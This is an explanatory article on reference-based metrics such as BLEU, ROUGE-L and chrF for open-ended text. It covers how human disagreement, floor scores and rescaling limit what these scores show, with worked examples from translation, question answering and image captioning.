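# Reference-based metrics for open-ended text, and the limits set by human disagreement

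## References, metrics and two kinds of human agreement

A reference-based metric scores a text by its similarity to one or more texts that people, or trusted models, wrote for the same input. Researchers use such metrics to evaluate software that produces language, such as translation systems, summarisers and chatbots. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in 2002. Human judges needed weeks or months to evaluate a translation system, while developers changed their systems daily and wanted to know at once which changes had helped. BLEU is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, so a program that measures closeness can stand in for the judges.

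This is unproblematic when a task has one right answer. Most writing tasks have many.

### One request, several good answers

A common test of creativity asks people for unusual uses of an everyday object. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) gives some answers for a rope. One person wrote "Create a swing," another wrote "Wear it as a belt," and a language model wrote "Use it as a lash." All three answers are acceptable, but they have almost nothing in common.

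Naming uses for a rope is an open-ended task, meaning that it has many acceptable answers, which differ in wording or content. Translation, summarising, advice and conversation are also open-ended, though to very different degrees. To use a reference-based metric, someone first has to choose a reference, which is a text written in advance for the same input. Suppose they choose the belt answer. The metric then compares it with the model's answer, which is called the candidate output, or just the output.

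A crude metric will do for illustration. Count the words that the two texts share, double that number, and divide by the total number of words in both. Identical texts get 1 and texts with no word in common get 0. The lash answer shares "it", "as" and "a" with the belt answer, so it scores 6/10, or 0.6. The swing answer, which a person wrote, shares only "a" and scores 2/8, or 0.25. By this measure the model did much better than the human, entirely on the strength of three small words. (Those three words form an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or characters, here with n = 3. Many metrics count n-grams because longer runs carry some information about word order.)

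A score of 0.6 is meaningless here, because "Boil it as a soup", a possible answer to a question about potatoes, also scores 0.6 against the belt answer. A metric's floor score is the score it gives to an irrelevant or trivial text, and any other score means little unless one knows the floor. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the floor on 11,528 questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit, using people's replies as references. Five language models answered the questions, and their average scores ranged from 21.1 to 22.6 out of 100 on a version of BLEU that counts single words. When the team paired each question with a model's answer to a different question, the average was still 16.6.

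A reference-free metric avoids the choice of reference by scoring an output from the input and the output alone. One can, for instance, show a language model the request about the rope and the lash answer and ask for a mark. A separate distinction concerns how the metric came about. A learned metric is a neural network that its developers trained to predict human quality ratings, and it may or may not look at a reference as well. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested metrics of every combination:

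| Metric | What it compares | Uses a reference | Trained on quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | runs of characters in the output and the reference | yes | no |
| BERTScore | a neural network's representations of the words in the output and the reference | yes | no |
| COMET-22 | source text, output and reference | yes | yes |
| CometKiwi | source text and output | no | yes |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | source text and output, following a written instruction | no | no |

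### Texts against texts, judgments against judgments

Evaluation papers often compare a metric's results with "human agreement", a phrase that refers to two largely unrelated quantities.

One kind of human agreement, the held-out human score, compares texts. We take one person's answer out of the pool and score it against the other people's answers, as if a system had produced it. With the swing answer held out and the belt answer as the reference, the score is 0.25 on the crude metric above. The other kind, rater agreement, requires no reference, because several people independently judge the quality of the same outputs and we measure how closely their judgments match.

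Either can be low while the other is high. Suppose two raters mark the swing and belt answers from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and both give each answer a 4. They agree perfectly, yet the held-out human score is still 0.25. Now take two other human answers from the same list, "Lasso cattle" and "Lasso cows and steer". Any metric that compares meaning will put these close together, so the held-out human score is high. But a rater who wants originality might give both of them a 1, and a rater who wants a use that works might give both a 5. (The marks are invented; the answers are real.)

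Human translations can have low text similarity to the references and still be rated clearly better than machine output. Papineni and colleagues scored two human translators and three machine systems from 0 to 1 on their similarity to two professional references. The better translator, a native speaker of English, got only 0.26. The other, a native speaker of neither language, got 0.19, and the best machine got 0.09. The ten English speakers who read the translations rated both human translators far above every machine.

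Raters can also differ considerably over the same translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Two raters of the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the rating procedure and the group of raters. Even when one rater scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 5 to 14 points. Raters also agree only modestly on where the errors are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between the passages that different human annotators marked as wrong was at most 0.51, where 1 means that they marked exactly the same words. This overlap measures something different from a held-out human score, so a value of about 0.5 on one is not comparable to the same value on the other.

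The confusion matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. If people's texts differ, one can collect more references or use a metric that recognises the same meaning in other words, but neither step makes raters more consistent. Clearer instructions may help with that. When Zouhar and colleagues gave raters a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores stood for, the average difference between two raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Instructing raters does not, however, make the reference texts more alike.

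Holding out a group of people instead of one person can give quite different results. Yang and colleagues split people's answers to the object-uses task into two equal halves and found that 89% of the answers in one half had a near neighbour in meaning in the other. Only 35% had one in an equally large set of answers from a language model, averaged over five open models at two settings each. So one person's answer can be a poor match for another's even when one group's answers cover most of another group's.

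### Single outputs, whole systems and the test of a metric

Segment-level evaluation compares the quality of two outputs for the same input, where a segment is a single unit of text such as a sentence or a paragraph. System-level evaluation compares the average quality of two systems over a whole test set, often hundreds of segments.

The second question is easier for a metric, because many of its mistakes cancel out. Papineni and colleagues describe a system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". BLEU penalises the phrase heavily although nothing is wrong with it. Over a large test set with references by several translators, this happens to every system at about the same rate, so it has little effect on the comparison between systems. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to match human judgment only on averages of this kind, so its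 score for a single sentence may not match.

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings of many outputs and check whether the metric's scores or rankings match them. This is called meta-evaluation. Lavie and colleagues did it at both the system level and the segment level. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the metric's scores and the human ratings ranked the same one higher, giving more credit when both also supported the difference with similar certainty. For segments, they compared only translations of the same source text, so that a metric gained no credit for merely separating easy texts from hard ones. Results at the two levels can differ sharply. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, was in the top group at the system level but the eighteenth at the segment level, while chrF, which only counts shared runs of characters, was in the fourth and second groups. A claim that a metric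 "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete without the level. Agreement also depends on the raters, whose own inconsistency limits how well any metric can appear to do.

### Comparing systems and training them

So far, the score has been used to compare existing systems. For that purpose, its absolute value hardly matters as long as better systems score higher.

The same score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, the metric scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) divides the existing ways of scoring open-ended text into reference-based metrics and language models that act as evaluators. Its experiments include two reference-based metrics as baselines.

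A metric used as a reward has to meet a stricter standard than one used only to compare systems, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including the metric's quirks. If a model were trained on the crude word count with the belt answer as the reference, the easiest way to raise its score would be to put "it as a" into every answer. In a comparison between systems that weren't trained on the metric, this quirk might affect them all equally and do no harm.

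Choosing outputs by their score can have this effect even without training. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, generated up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents, then kept the one that reference-free metrics scored best. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian. The Russian was fluent, and the metrics scored it above correct Kazakh. A system is metric-tuned if a metric was used to train it or to select its outputs, and a high score from that metric is weak evidence that the system is good.

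### Why most of the evidence comes from translation

Testing a metric requires outputs from many systems, references and human ratings, all for the same inputs. Machine translation is one of the few fields that have long collected these together, largely through WMT, an annual meeting that began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016. WMT is built around shared tasks, in which the organisers publish texts, teams submit their systems' output, and the results are released together. WMT's *Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) lists ten such tasks for that year. Lavie and colleagues report that the data for the task that tests metrics covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. Professional translators had written references from scratch for 14 of the pairs, and in most pairs each translation received two independent human ratings. Ratings from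 earlier years are also used to train learned metrics such as COMET-22.

Human references have recently become a less reliable standard. *REBEAL* (2026) uses the errors that expert annotators found to rank WMT's human references among the systems of the same year. In 2022 and 2023 the reference came first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 the references came second, sixth, eighth and ninth. The organisers have also changed their approach. The plan for the main translation task at WMT (2026) lists 23 translation directions, many with no human reference. For the metrics task, WMT (2026) announced references made from machine output that either people had corrected or software had selected and reviewed. The second kind, called pseudo-references, are not obviously worse for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind of reference, using texts that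 also had a from-scratch human translation. Agreement with the raters' ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human ones, where 1 means an identical order.

Translation is also unusually constrained for an open-ended task. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) distinguish two reasons why people's texts differ. People may want to say different things, or they may word the same thing differently. In translation, the source text determines what to say "almost unequivocally", so the differences are mostly in wording. In the BLEU paper, three professional translators of one Chinese sentence called its subject a "guide to action", a "guiding principle" and a "practical guide", but all three wrote that the army always obeys the party. In conversation, the content can vary too. When asked "How is your day?", one person may reply "Fantastic, thank you!"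 and another "I asked you first".

Giulianelli and colleagues measured the difference on four tasks, using datasets with at least five human-written texts for each input. They drew random pairs of texts for the same input and computed how far apart they were in words, grammar and meaning. The distances were small for translation and for rewriting sentences in simpler language. Stories were much further apart in words and meaning, and dialogue replies were furthest apart on every measure, with many pairs sharing no words. The dialogue figure is probably somewhat too high, since the same annotator often wrote several replies and could deliberately vary them. The story figure may be too low, because the writers posted on a public forum where they could read each other's stories first.

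Translation is close to the best case for references. A metric that fails there because good texts differ from one another will probably fail worse on advice or conversation, where they differ more. Success in translation is much weaker evidence about other tasks, because it may depend on a source text that fixes nearly everything the output should say.

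## What a human score of about 0.5 against references means

On many open-ended tasks, a competent person's text scores about 0.5 out of 1 when a metric compares it with other people's. The score depends heavily on how often people happen to give the same answer, which may have little to do with how good their answers are. It also depends on the metric, the number of references and how the researchers picked the human text. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that people did the task half right, and a machine could score higher.

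### Published human scores

In the 2002 BLEU experiment, Papineni and colleagues scored the better of their two human translators on about 500 sentences from 40 news stories. The translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, while the three machine systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09 against two. A translation has more chances to match with four references, and Papineni and colleagues warned against even rough comparisons between scores based on different numbers of references.

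Most of the later figures use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. For each of four datasets, the table gives the ROUGE-L scores of humans and of a strong system of the time. MS MARCO has questions that people typed into Bing, with answers that editors wrote from web pages. NarrativeQA has questions about the plots of books and films, DuReader has questions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, and COCO has photographs with captions by crowdworkers.

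| Task | Human ROUGE-L | Machine ROUGE-L | Date of machine result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, first version | 0.470 | 0.497 | March 2018 |
| MS MARCO, second version, short answers | 0.539 | 0.540 | June 2019 |
| MS MARCO, second version, full sentences | 0.632 | 0.498 | December 2019 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.570 | 0.599 | January 2019 |
| DuReader | 0.574 | 0.442 | May 2018 |
| COCO, 5 references | 0.484 | 0.530 | 2015 |
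| COCO, 40 references | 0.626 | – | – |

The human scores are less comparable than they look, because researchers obtained them in different ways. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) had two human answers to each question. It scored one against the other, but scored machine answers against both. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) collected one extra human caption for every test image. It scored that caption against five others and, for a random 5,000 images, against forty. Using forty references instead of five raised the human ROUGE-L score from 0.484 to 0.626 and the human BLEU score from 0.217 to 0.471.

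For the second version of MS MARCO, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) used a more generous procedure. They had five of their best editors each answer the same 1,427 questions and, for each question, kept the answer with the highest ROUGE-L. The result overstates a typical editor's score. There is also some doubt about the score for short answers, which is 0.737 in the paper but 0.539 on Microsoft's leaderboard, the source of the MS MARCO figures in the table. The reason for the gap is unclear. For full sentences, the two sources agree to within 0.002.

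Nearly equal human scores can reflect quite different situations. People scored 0.570 on NarrativeQA and, according to *Multi-Passage Machine Reading Comprehension with Cross-Passage Answer Verification* (2018), 0.574 on DuReader. But their BLEU scores, which depend on shared runs of up to four words, were 0.197 and 0.561. Much of this difference is probably because NarrativeQA's answers average fewer than five words, so two answers rarely share a run of four even when they mean the same thing.

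### Where machines passed the human score

Microsoft's leaderboards record when systems overtook the human score. A system by the Chinese company Yuanfudao passed it on the first version of MS MARCO in March 2018, and one by Alibaba passed it by 0.001 on the short answers of the second version in June 2019. No system had come close on full sentences when Microsoft closed the competition in October 2020. On the short answers, more than thirty entries beat the human score on BLEU-1, which counts single words, but only one beat it on ROUGE-L, and none did if the correct human ROUGE-L is 0.737.

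*Multi-Style Generative Reading Comprehension* (Nishida, Saito and colleagues, 2019) reports a ROUGE-L of 0.599 on NarrativeQA for its system, Masque, against the human score of 0.570. The comparison favoured Masque, because its answers were scored against two references and the human answers against only one. Scores also depend on the form of the answer. Masque could write in two styles, one learned from NarrativeQA and the other from MS MARCO's full sentences. When it answered the NarrativeQA questions in the MS MARCO style, its ROUGE-L fell to 0.501, which Nishida and colleagues attribute to the difference in style.

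These comparisons used only automatic metrics, so they don't show whether people preferred the machines' answers. The 2015 COCO captioning challenge also had people judge image captions. Human captions came eighth on CIDEr, a metric that gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole set of images. They scored 0.854, while Google's winning system, the subject of *Show and Tell* (2016), scored 0.943. But judges rated Google's caption as good as or better than a human caption in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 63.8% when a person had written the caption being tested.

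Captioning systems improved much over the next six years, but the contradiction remained. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) took 500 COCO images, each with one human caption and four machine captions, and scored all five against the same four references. The best machine scored higher than the human captions on ROUGE-L (56.5 to 50.4, out of 100) and on BLEU (33.3 to 26.2). Human captions ranked 250th on the public COCO leaderboard at the time. Yet raters who did not know where each caption came from scored the human captions higher, by 4.56 to 4.25 out of 5. The raters were four of the paper's authors, who had also written the scoring rules, so an independent replication would be welcome. Still, their individual scores agreed closely, and the human captions were ahead on accuracy and on how much of the picture they covered.

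These machine results come from systems of 2015 and 2021, and today's systems are much stronger. People may well prefer a current model's caption or answer to a crowdworker's. The metrics' mistake about the older systems is still instructive because it has a simple cause that does not depend on how good the systems are.

### The advantage of the commonest answer

Suppose we ask people what causes traffic jams, and every sensible answer has one of three meanings. In this invented example, 60% say there are too many cars, 30% blame accidents and roadworks, and 10% say that one driver brakes and the braking spreads backwards. Suppose also that the three answers are equally good, and that the metric always scores a pair of answers 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. The reference is one randomly chosen person's answer.

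The held-out human score is the probability that two people give the same answer. Both say "too many cars" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both blame accidents with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both mention braking with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. These add up to 0.46, which is below one half even though nobody gave a poor answer and the metric scored every pair correctly.

A system that always outputs "too many cars" matches the reference 60% of the time, so it scores 0.60. This is well above the human score, although by assumption its answers are no better than anyone else's. A system that always outputs the braking explanation scores 0.10, and an excellent answer that nobody else gave scores 0.

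A system that usually gives the most common answer can outscore humans even if the rest of its answers are nonsense. In a long test where every question has the same 60/30/10 split, a system that gives the most common answer to 80% of the questions and nonsense to the rest scores 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, compared with 0.46 for humans.

Whatever the shares are, the most common answer scores at least as high as the average person. If people give the possible answers with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the held-out human score is the sum of the squares, *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, and the most common answer scores the largest share, *p*ₘₐₓ. No share exceeds *p*ₘₐₓ, so the sum of the squares is at most *p*ₘₐₓ × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …), which equals *p*ₘₐₓ because the shares add up to 1. The two scores are equal only when all the answers that people give are equally common.

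Published scores can depend heavily on the study's design, as the same arithmetic shows. If the metric gives credit for matching either of two references, as it roughly did for machines on NarrativeQA, an ordinary person's expected score in the traffic example rises from 0.46 to 0.68. If the researchers keep the best of five people's answers, as they did for MS MARCO, the human score rises to 0.88.

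A reference score depends on both an answer's quality and how close it is to what most people would have written. A system that scores higher than humans may be writing better answers than people do, or only more typical ones.

Real metrics give partial credit, so the effect also appears at the level of single words. Chen and colleagues modelled the probability *p* that a person uses a word when what it describes is in the picture. This probability is high for "elephant", because elephants are hard to ignore and the word has no common synonym, and low for "bright". If people choose their words independently, the chance that a correct word appears in none of *k* references is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With five references and a word that 10% of people would use, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so someone who notices a detail that few others mention usually gets no credit for it.

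One picture that Kasai and colleagues used shows a damaged fire hydrant, with water all over the street and a rainbow in the spray. The human caption, which mentioned the damage and the rainbow, scored 120.5 on CIDEr. A machine caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", scored 205.2. A second machine caption, identical except for "spewing" in place of "spraying", scored 139.2. The raters gave both machine captions 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for coverage, because neither mentioned the rainbow. They gave the human caption 5 for both.

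Captioning systems of that period tended to produce stock sentences. *Show and Tell* reports that its system's top caption matched a training sentence word for word about 80% of the time. Current models may also give stock answers on some tasks. In the 2026 study of unusual uses for objects, a model's answers were close to far fewer of people's answers than other people's answers were.

A fair objection to the traffic example is that answers are seldom equally good. The most common answer to a factual question is usually right, and a caption that mentions what the others mention has probably identified the main subject. When the more common answers are also better, a typical answer deserves its higher score. The three translation systems of 2002 scored far below the human translators, and the raters also judged them far worse. But we can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from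 quality, and this is hardest to judge near or above the human score, where obvious errors no longer dominate.

### Different tests with the same average

Two tests of 100 questions can each have a held-out human score of 0.5 for different reasons. In one test, half the questions are like NarrativeQA's "In what year did Rogers awaken from his deep slumber?", which everyone answers with 2419, so they score 1. The other half are opinion questions to which no two people's answers share a word, so they score 0. In the other test, every question scores 0.5 because people agree on the content and share half of the words. For example, "Her son" and "Dana's son", as answers to NarrativeQA's question about how Oscar is related to Dana, share one word out of two, so they would score 0.5 on the crude word count from the rope example.

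A system score of 0.4 means different things in the two tests. In the first, the system got ten of the fifty factual questions wrong, which is a real failure, and scored zero on every opinion question. It would be better to score the factual questions separately and evaluate the opinions some other way. In the second test, the system might only word its answers a little differently from most people. A metric that recognises paraphrases could check this, but it would help little with the opinion questions in the first test, where people's answers differ in meaning.

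Published human scores vary this much within a single dataset. *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (2022) introduced FairytaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, and reports a human score for each type of question. On the test set, the score was 0.864 for questions about characters, 0.755 for setting, 0.533 for feelings and 0.366 for predictions. The unweighted average over all seven types is 0.63, but few types have a score close to that.

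Scores for individual question types are less stable than the overall score because each type has fewer questions. The human score for predictions was 0.366 on the test set but 0.605 on the validation set, a separate group of questions that developers use while they build a system. On the validation set, a trained system scored higher than humans on feelings, 0.517 to 0.453, but lower on the six other types. Perhaps it had learned which of several near-synonyms, such as "sad" and "upset", the reference writers usually chose.

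### Floor scores on long answers

On long answers, the floor score can come close to the human score. Any two long English texts will share many common words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score will be above zero even if their content is unrelated.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured how human answers score against other human answers on ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer questions in a paragraph or more. Each question had 12 human answers on average. For the human score, they compared the longest answer to each question with the others, which gave a ROUGE-L of 21.2 out of 100. A randomly chosen answer to a different question scored 16.2. Repeating the question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0.

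For one question about shielding electronics, a passage about fast and slow lanes on the internet scored 19.4 and a human answer scored 18.6. The human answer discussed grounding, gaps in the metal and how to seal the container.

Krishna and colleagues' own system led the public leaderboard and scored 24.4, clearly above the human score. They showed volunteers its answers next to the longest human answers. The volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. Many said afterwards that both answers were fluent but that one eventually wandered off the subject. The volunteers were not experts, and each pair of answers got only one rating, as *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out. But with about 200 ratings and so large a margin, chance is unlikely to have produced the preference.

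Two features of the data probably exaggerated the system's lead. Longer answers get a higher ROUGE-L, and this system wrote long answers, averaging 187 words. The people on Reddit could also read earlier answers before writing their own, and may have tried to add something new. That would make their answers less alike than independent ones, and so lower the human score.

The floor was still high in the 2026 measurements on r/AskReddit, where the gap in scores between answers to the right question and answers to the wrong one was similarly small.

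### Rescaling by the human score

A natural remedy is to put every score on a scale that runs from the floor to the human score:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (human score − floor)

An irrelevant text then gets about 0 and a held-out human text gets 1. The table shows the results of this formula for ELI5, with the random answer as the floor and the longest human answer as the human score. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that look up documents before they answer.

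| Text | ROUGE-L | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | −0.02 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 | 0 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 0.46 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | 1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 1.64 |

The rescaled numbers correct for the credit that any text of the right kind would receive. RAG's raw score was 16.1, but its rescaled score shows that it did no better than random answers on this metric. Rescaling also shows how much of the distance between the floor and the human score a gain covers on each task. On NarrativeQA, Kočiský and colleagues trained a model that saw the questions but never the stories. It scored 13.2, which can serve as a rough floor. The human score is about 44 points higher, so a gain of one point covers about 2% of the distance. On ELI5 the distance is 5 points, so a gain of one point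 covers 20%.

Because the two end points are so close together, the rescaled score depends heavily on which texts define them. The copied question is as reasonable a floor as the random answer, since neither answers the question. Using it as the floor raises the system's rescaled score from 1.64 to 3.67. Krishna and colleagues also computed a more generous human score of 26.2 from the two most similar human answers to each question. With that score and the original floor, the system gets 0.82, which is below the human score. Readers therefore need to know which texts defined 0 and 1 to interpret a rescaled score.

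Some items have no usable scale. If people's answers to a question are no more alike than answers to different questions, the human score equals the floor and the formula divides by zero. An average over the whole test hides these items, even though the references are least useful for them.

Rescaling does not remove the advantage of typical answers either. In the traffic example the floor is 0 and the human score is 0.46, so the system that always gives the most common answer gets 0.60 / 0.46 = 1.30. Its answers are still exactly as good as everyone else's, so it would be misleading to report this as 130% of human performance. The formula subtracts the same number from every system's score and divides by the same positive number, so it can never change which of two systems scores higher. On ELI5, the system still scores above the human answers that the volunteers preferred.

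## How word-overlap metrics score a text

A metric's ranking of systems depends on what it counts, whether or not its scores are rescaled. BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF count the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, regardless of meaning. Working out the scores for a short sentence by hand shows where they go wrong.

### BLEU, step by step

BLEU begins with precision, the share of an output's words that also occur in a reference. Precision alone is easy to inflate. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the output "the the the the the the the" for a sentence about a cat on a mat. All seven words occur in the references, so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the most times the word occurs in any single reference. No reference has "the" more than twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

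BLEU applies the same rule to runs of two, three and four words. The BLEU paper's example is a Chinese sentence about the army and the party, with three professional translations as references. A good candidate translation is "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military always obeys the ...". A poor one is "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct".

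| Length of run | Good candidate | Poor candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 17/18 | 8/14 |
| 2 words | 10/17 | 1/13 |
| 3 words | 7/16 | 0/12 |
| 4 words | 4/15 | 0/11 |

The paper gives the first two rows, and the same rules produce the others. Every word of the good candidate except "obeys" appears in at least one reference. More than half of the poor candidate's words also match, because it is on the right subject, but its only matching pair of adjacent words is "It is". Longer runs separate the two candidates much more clearly because they depend on word order. The matches can come from different references. The good candidate gets credit for "ensures that the military" from one translator and for "of the party" from another.

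BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. For the good candidate this is (17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15)^¼, or about 0.50. Halving one of the precisions lowers this mean by the same proportion, whichever one it is. An ordinary average would depend mostly on single words, because precision falls steeply as the runs get longer.

Precision also does not penalize an output for leaving things out. The two-word output "of the" would score 2/2 on single words and 1/1 on pairs. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, the share of the reference's words that the output contains. Recall works badly when there are several references, as Papineni and colleagues show with "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". An output that included all three adverbs would have the highest recall even though it would be the worst English.

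BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. Let *c* be the total length of the outputs and *r* the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the output. If *c* is greater than *r*, the penalty is 1 and has no effect. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*). Outputs 10% shorter than the references lose about a tenth of their score, and outputs half as long lose almost two thirds. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ as the four precisions, the whole formula is:

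BLEU = brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

BLEU computes all these quantities over a whole test set rather than averaging sentence scores. It adds up the clipped matches across all sentences and divides by the total number of n-grams. Scored on its own, the poor candidate would do no better than random words, because none of its three-word runs match and the product is therefore zero. Over hundreds of sentences, some runs of every length nearly always match, so the product is not zero.

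### How ROUGE-L and chrF differ

ROUGE-L, the metric behind most of the human scores in the previous section, uses the longest sequence of words that the reference and the output share in order, rather than runs of a fixed length. If that sequence has *L* words, the reference has *m* and the output has *n*, then recall is *L*/*m* and precision is *L*/*n*. The score combines the two, and equals 2*L*/(*m* + *n*) when they are weighted equally.

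ROUGE-L scores an output by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference in the same order, even if other words come between them. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), uses the reference "police killed the gunman" as an example. The output "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 3/4. "The gunman kill police" reverses the meaning and scores 2/4, for "the gunman". A metric that counted only matching pairs of adjacent words would score these two outputs equally, because "the gunman" is the one matching pair in each. But ROUGE-L also gives 2/4 to "the gunman police killed", because it counts only one of the two matching phrases, "the gunman" or "police killed".

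Because ROUGE-L includes recall, it needs no brevity penalty. With several references, it compares the output with each one separately and keeps the best score, so an output can't get credit for combining wording from different references, as it can in BLEU. The weighting of recall and precision varies, and in the summarisation contests for which Lin developed the metric, only recall counted.

The version of chrF that Lavie and colleagues used at WMT compares runs of one to six characters, ignores spaces, and gives recall more weight than precision. BLEU and ROUGE-L count "kill" and "killed" as different words, but chrF gives credit for the letters they share, which helps in languages where a word takes many endings. It gives almost no credit for "shot" in place of "killed", although "shot" may be the better paraphrase.

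### The cost of a missing "not"

Suppose the reference is "The committee did not approve the plan". One system writes "The committee did approve the plan", which is false. Another writes "The panel rejected the proposal", which is correct.

| Measure | False sentence | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Two-word runs matched | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Three-word runs matched | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
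| Four-word runs matched | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| ROUGE-L, recall and precision equal | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| chrF | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The correct sentence shares only its two uses of "the" with the reference. Neither sentence has a matching run of four words, so each would get a BLEU of zero by itself. When BLEU is computed over a whole test set, though, the false sentence adds 12 matches to the totals and the correct one adds 2. The false sentence does much better on all three metrics. "Not" counts as one word out of seven, so leaving it out lowers the scores about as much as leaving out any other word in the middle of the sentence.

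The example is extreme, but BLEU also responds weakly to meaning on real data. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) used pairs of texts in six languages that people had rated for similarity of meaning. From the lowest of four rating bands to the highest, the average BLEU score rose only from 9 to 14. The paper's own metric, based on question answering, rose from 9 to 72.

### Why errors can average out

Mistakes like these can cancel out over a whole test set, as in the case of "East Asian economy", but they don't always. Suppose that a harmless paraphrase lowers a translation's score by 10 points, and that two systems of similar design each paraphrase in 20% of their sentences. Each loses about 2 points on average, so the difference between them doesn't change. But in a test of 50 sentences, one system might paraphrase 14 times and the other 7 times, which would put them 1.4 points apart by chance. Chance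 differences like this shrink with the square root of the number of sentences, so they are about a tenth as large in a test a hundred times as long.

Now suppose that the second system paraphrases in half of its sentences, because its developers built it in a different way. It loses 5 points where the first loses 2, and this gap of 3 points remains however many sentences we add. A longer test only makes us more confident in the wrong answer. The measured difference between two systems is the sum of three parts:

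measured difference = difference in quality + difference in average error + chance

Scoring more sentences reduces only the chance part of a metric's error. When two systems are compared, the average errors cancel if the metric's scores are wrong equally often and by equal amounts for both. This is plausible for two versions of one system, but much less so for systems that work differently.

The original BLEU experiment shows how closely word-overlap scores can match human ratings. Papineni and colleagues divided their 500 sentences into 20 blocks and scored each block separately. The two best machines averaged 0.081 and 0.090, and this small difference was consistent enough across the blocks that it was unlikely to be due to chance. English speakers also rated the higher-scoring machine slightly better, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. Across the three machines and two human translators, the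 correlation between BLEU and these ratings was 0.99, where 1 means that the ratings rise in an exact straight line with BLEU.

Averaging still helps with recent systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that in WMT's 2026 tests, chrF scored 0.890 out of 1 for agreement with people when comparing pairs of systems, while the best metric scored 0.924.

### Systems that differ in kind

By the mid-2000s, conference papers routinely reported a higher BLEU score as proof of a better translation system, often without showing any translations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for better translation.

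"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" (2006) counts how many different outputs can get the same score. One machine translation from a 2005 evaluation begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and continues with a garbled clause about Miami. It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and therefore 17 pairs of neighbouring words, of which 10 occur in a reference. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that don't match gives eight pieces. Rearranging these pieces breaks none of the matching runs, so the score can't fall. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible orders, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". In general, a sentence with *k* words and *b* matching pairs has (*k* − *b*)! such orders, and for some sentences in the evaluation the number was above 10⁷³. Replacing the unmatched words "when" and "taken"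 with any others, such as "black" and "helicopters", doesn't lower the score either.

No real system would produce most of these sentences, and Callison-Burch and colleagues call the argument theoretical. The argument also weakens as translations improve, because a sentence with only two unmatched word pairs has three pieces, which can be arranged in only six orders. Their evidence from real systems is stronger.

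In the 2005 evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, seven Arabic-to-English translation entries received both human and BLEU scores. The entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. For adequacy, or how much of the reference's content a translation conveys, a linear fit to BLEU scores explained only 14% of the variation in human scores, but 87% when that top-ranked entry was left out.

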